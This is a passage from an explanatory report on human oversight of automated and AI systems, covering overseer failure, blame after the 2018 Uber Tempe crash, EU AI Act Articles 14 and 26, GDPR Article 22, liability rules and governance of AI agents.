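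Their remedies therefore include roles and schedules as well as interfaces. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI. The person who approves an output would not gain from approving it, and employers would drop targets that reward speed. They also propose "canaries", known errors that an organisation plants in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Missing one would be a reason to give the overseer a break or more training.

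Some of these ideas have better support than others. Canaries at least measure the right thing, and Anthropic's altered permission request was in effect one. Another of the ideas, asking people to record their own view before seeing the machine's, failed in the heart-sound trial. Faas and colleagues found that a filter which let tutors choose conversations to review made the work more stimulating, but this does not establish that tutors caught more errors. Better design can probably restore a good deal of attention. It is much less certain that it can preserve expertise over years when the agent does most of the work, because most of the trials last only an hour or so.

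### The moral crumple zone

Overseers who miss errors because of how their job is designed may become what the anthropologist Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thought that the human in an automated system can instead protect the technology and the company behind it, by taking the moral and legal blame when the system fails.

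An overseer is not in a crumple zone if she could easily have prevented what she is blamed for, even if blaming her is convenient for her employer. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that a faulty system may stay in use because everyone believes they have found the culprit.

### The crash in Tempe

The most discussed case of this kind is the Uber crash of March 2018, in which a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, according to The Parliament Magazine.

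The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away and travelling at about 40 miles an hour. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed the classification several times. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from her.

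No human could have used that warning. But the operator's job was to watch the road throughout, and she had spent much of the trip looking down while her phone streamed a television programme. The board found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road because of her phone.

The board also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests, and it had no adequate way to counter the complacency that sets in when a machine usually drives well. It had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The board listed these failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk.

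The legal consequences differed for Uber and the operator. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and the company settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

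This fits Elish's description only in part. The operator had a working brake and several seconds in which an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg, so she had more than a little control. But Uber gave one person a monotonous task at which people are known to fail, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and seldom looked at the evidence that operators were distracted. The operator was at fault, and she was the only one a criminal court punished. One can think her conviction fair and still think Uber deserved more of the blame.

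### How people divide blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to read about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in primary control and the other could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human.

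This moderately supports Elish's claim. Participants blamed the machine when it alone was at fault, so people do not automatically blame the human. But they blamed the machine less in the kind of case that matters most for oversight, where the system errs and the overseer fails to correct it, as happened in Tempe. The experiment did not include an overseer who had been unable to act, so it cannot show whether people blame someone who had almost no control. The drone overseers in *Don't blame me* did take their own lack of choice into account. It is unclear whether a jury would be as understanding, but one jury in a civil case against Tesla did blame the company alongside an inattentive driver.

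Doctors may be blamed for overruling an AI as well as for trusting it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase or Decrease Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. If the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. If it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports newer research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

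Such findings should trouble anyone who relies on doctors to catch errors. In the example of the 1,000 reports, 99 of the overseer's 107 objections were wrong. If she could be sued over each wrong objection for ignoring the computer, she has good reason to object only when she is nearly certain. She would then raise about 10 false alarms instead of 99, but she would catch only 4 of the 10 errors instead of 8.

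## How the law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to arrange oversight between the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Neither of its two main articles on oversight imposes a duty on the overseer herself. The Act leaves compensation for harm to other laws, so whether a court can make the overseer pay for a wrong objection is a separate legal question from whether anyone had to appoint her.

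### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

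The overseers must then be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table lists what each might require for the CT tool.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this might take |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for small bleeds, and a monthly count of misses |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training that includes old scans the tool got wrong |
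| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 30 percent means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A report that the radiologist can set aside or rewrite |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A button that suspends the tool and returns its scans to the ordinary reading list |

The first three items mostly concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. Article 14 does not cover the overseer's motives or set a minimum share of errors that she must catch. The item on automation bias is probably the weakest because it requires only awareness, which was not enough to protect the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

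A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing camera images of faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches. Only 1 percent of false matches get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent do if the second person always agrees with the first, so the benefit depends on the second person checking the match independently.

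The Act's Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The operator may already have formed a view, which makes a separate check harder. EU or national law can also waive the requirement if it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

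The two-person check is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no one may act on a match until both people have confirmed it. It counts as human oversight under the Act, but Baum and Laux regard human oversight as always corrective. This is not a contradiction, because they do not aim to explain the Act's terms, but a compliance officer who relied on their definition alone would miss a form of oversight that the Act requires.

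### What the deployer must supply

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", since a stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. A hospital that had an untrained night nurse sign off the CT tool's scores would not comply, even if the supplier had built everything Article 14 requires.

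Article 26 does not specify how many reports one person may check in a shift. "Support" arguably includes enough time, so giving the radiologist two minutes for each report might be a breach. The deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Someone who questions a decision a year later may therefore find that the log no longer exists.

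A company cannot escape these duties by adding a person to the process. Under the Commission's draft guidance, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Some systems can qualify for an exemption on other grounds, but the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that human oversight alone is not enough, because it does not change what people use the system for.

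Authorities can fine a provider or deployer that breaches its obligations, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover in the more serious cases, but the fine does not compensate the patient.

### Dates, standards and guidance

Neither article applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026.

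| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is part of a product under other EU safety laws, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service by then | Only if their design later changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

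If the CT tool counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, the high-risk rules apply to it from 2 August 2028. A private hospital that bought it before then might not have to meet Article 26 at all, provided the supplier never changed the tool significantly. The supplier's duties could also shrink. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can then limit the corresponding requirements in Articles 9 to 15. This power covers Article 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

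Overseers of high-risk systems will need to be competent, but for now the duty closest to training them is a weaker one that covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", though since the amendment they explicitly do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Much also depends on technical standards, because a provider that follows a harmonised European standard can have its system presumed to comply with the Act. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which appeared in August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft is not specific to any sector and is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The standard will therefore probably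 help the CT tool's supplier more than the hospital, which has to decide how many radiologists to put on the night shift.

Such a standard may largely determine what "effectively" means in practice, so it matters who writes it. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

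The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026. Guidance on the obligations of providers and deployers is to follow, and the amended Act requires it to cover both Article 14 and Article 26. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already offers a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

### Automated decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as when software turns them down for a loan.

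The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has the right to demand human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision. The law thus requires either a human in the original decision or, under these two exceptions, access to one afterwards.

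The leading case concerns SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since lenders decided whether to grant loans.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, applicants could not get the score explained, because the lender would be unable to explain it and SCHUFA would not have to. Under the ruling, the rules on automated decisions still apply to SCHUFA when a bank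 clerk makes the final choice but nearly always follows the score.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided violating Article 22 by involving people more closely. This goes slightly further than the ruling, which left the German court to decide whether an exception applied.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR, on accountability, makes the controller responsible for complying with principles such as fairness and accuracy, and for being able to demonstrate that it complies. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. A bank cannot transfer this obligation to a clerk who reviews an AI system's scores. If a regulator asks whether the clerk's reviews had any effect, the bank needs evidence, such as how often clerks departed from the score and why.

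### Present or effective

Baum and Laux interpret the wording of Article 22 as making compliance depend on whether a human was present in the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as making it depend on whether the human oversaw the system effectively. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop who approves everything. Chiodo and colleagues see less difference because, in their view, both laws rule out trivial monitoring: the guidance on Article 22 requires "meaningful" oversight, and Article 14 requires "effective" oversight.

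The table applies these readings to two ways in which a bank might handle loan refusals.

| Arrangement | Article 22, following Baum and Laux | Article 22, following Chiodo and colleagues | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk must approve each refusal but never reads the file | The wording appears to allow it | Not enough, because the clerk adds nothing | Not effective oversight |
| Refusals go out by default, but a trained supervisor can rewrite them first | Probably solely automated when the supervisor does nothing | Possibly enough, because the supervisor can change the result | Can be effective oversight |

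On Baum and Laux's reading, a bank that relies on a supervisor could satisfy Article 14 and still breach Article 22, because no human would take part in most refusals. Once both laws apply, the bank may need someone who takes part in each decision as well as someone who can oversee the system effectively.

Chiodo and colleagues' view is closer to how authorities apply Article 22. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. The SCHUFA ruling similarly depended on how far lenders relied on the score. The United Kingdom has since written the idea into a 2025 act, which defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Baum and Laux limit their claim to the wording of Article 22, so this practice does not refute them, but a bank that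 relied only on that wording would be taking a risk.

Their claim about Article 14 is less certain. The article lists a stop button among the overseer's tools, and a person who can only stop a factory robot may be an effective overseer of it. Whether trivial monitoring is enough therefore seems to depend on the system.

Chiodo and colleagues also criticise both laws for focusing on a human who enters late in the process. They want regulators to specify setups with involved interaction, in which the program requests input from the person several times. Without such help, they argue, the person might have to be "superhuman" to protect people's rights.

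### Whether such laws make things worse

Ben Green raises a more basic objection to legal requirements for human oversight. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that by relying on it, the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can defend a dubious risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and when the score causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

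He proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm. A welfare agency, for example, would have to test whether caseworkers can spot the software's false fraud flags before using it to accuse anyone.

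The first charge fits much of the experimental evidence, but this does not mean that removing the human is safer. In Michigan, 93 percent of fraud accusations made without a human reviewer were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those that involved one. Green could reply that a system with either error rate should never have passed review, and that the presence of human reviewers would have made the system with the lower rate look acceptable.

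Another reply to Green is that a person may be there to give reasons or show respect, since catching errors is only one of the roles that Crootof and colleagues list. This reply works only where a law states such a purpose, and in many policies the stated purpose is accuracy.

Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible but would redesign their role. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he borrows safeguards that democracies use against incompetence and bad incentives among people in power, such as collective decisions and limited terms of office. This is compatible with Green's requirement for evidence, but the two still disagree about how much to rely on the overseer once a system is running. Prior approval cannot catch a fault that appears two years later, so an agency that passed Green's test would still need someone to watch the system.

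### Who pays for the harm

The EU law scholar Melanie Fink warns that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", bearing liability that would otherwise fall on others. The term is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone" but emphasizes who pays. Article 14 might increase the danger, since a supplier that has given the overseer an explanation, a warning and a stop button can more easily argue that the harm was the overseer's fault.

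EU law partly blocks that argument for injuries. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even if it was not careless. If a third party's act or omission also contributed to the injury, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same.

Suppose the CT tool misses a bleed because it is defective, and the radiologist, who should have noticed the bleed, misses it too. The patient can still claim the full damages from the manufacturer. Because of the radiologist's mistake, the manufacturer may then try to recover part of those damages from the hospital under national law.

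The patient still has to show that the tool was defective, and an error that any good diagnostic tool would sometimes make may not count as a defect. The directive also does not cover someone who loses a job or a loan but suffers no injury or other kind of damage it lists. That person would need a different legal basis, such as discrimination law or the GDPR's right to compensation.

### Two treatments of the person in the driver's seat

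The law can treat a person differently when a machine has partly replaced them, as it does with self-driving cars. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in a self-driving car who could take control but is not driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company responsible for the feature.

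The immunity does not cover duties unrelated to steering or speed, such as insuring the car, and the user-in-charge must remain fit to drive. The car can also issue a "transition demand", and a user who fails to take over within the time allowed loses the immunity. Under a 2018 act, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the 2024 act fully in the second half of 2027.

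The immunity does not protect people who supervise. Under the act, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If the design requires a driver to watch the road, the driver remains legally responsible, as would an operator like the one in the Tempe crash. British law relieves people of blame only when they no longer have to monitor the car, and the car needs a safety authorisation before they can stop monitoring it.

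In the American case *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault for a crash in which the driver was supposed to be supervising Autopilot. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

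In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, the jury's percentages had to add up to 100, so assigning more blame to the driver meant assigning less to Tesla. But the driver did not absorb all the liability. The jury could hold both that he should have watched the road and that Tesla should have done more to prevent him from looking away.

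The British immunity concerns criminal offences and the Florida verdict concerned damages, so the two approaches are not direct alternatives. The British rule lets a person know their legal position before the journey begins, though that position changes sharply when a transition demand expires. A jury can weigh everything that happened, but neither the driver nor the manufacturer can know in advance what percentages of fault it will assign.

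### Rules for AI agents

Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act treats an AI agent as an AI system, with no separate category for agents, and that the rules for it depend mainly on what it does and whom it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 of the Act will apply to it, and Article 22 of the GDPR may already apply. A customer-service agent usually only has to meet transparency rules and general data protection law. The professor's correspondence agent is probably not high-risk either, so Articles 14 and 26 would not require her to watch it.

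Organisations can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. As Data Protection Report notes, a company that creates an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, can become the agent's provider. The company then has to make effective oversight possible, even if it knows little about the underlying model.

The 2026 amendment addresses this problem by giving duties to the original provider when another company turns its system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing where relevant. The original provider does not have these duties if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores this condition could therefore have to give its overseers an explanation that it has no right to get from the original provider.

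The supplier of the general-purpose model that an agent runs on has separate obligations. For the most powerful models, an EU code of practice calls for suppliers to allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. "Oversight" here means supervising how the company manages risk, which is close to what Cullen and Brennan found on fund boards. The code also requires suppliers to give the people with these responsibilities resources, including access to information and computing power.

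Nannini and colleagues found that the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

Singapore acted sooner, publishing a voluntary governance framework for AI agents through its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and access, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It recommends choosing checkpoints that require human approval, such as before an irreversible action, and regularly checking that this approval still works. The regular checks matter most, given the approval fatigue in Anthropic's test. But because the framework is voluntary, it does not determine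 who is liable if a person approves the wrong action.

No reported judgment yet seems to divide fault between the principal an AI agent acted for and a separate person who reviewed its work. In the nearest well-known case, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline liable for what appeared on its website. No employee had checked the chatbot's answer before the passenger relied on it, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much blame a reviewer would have shared.
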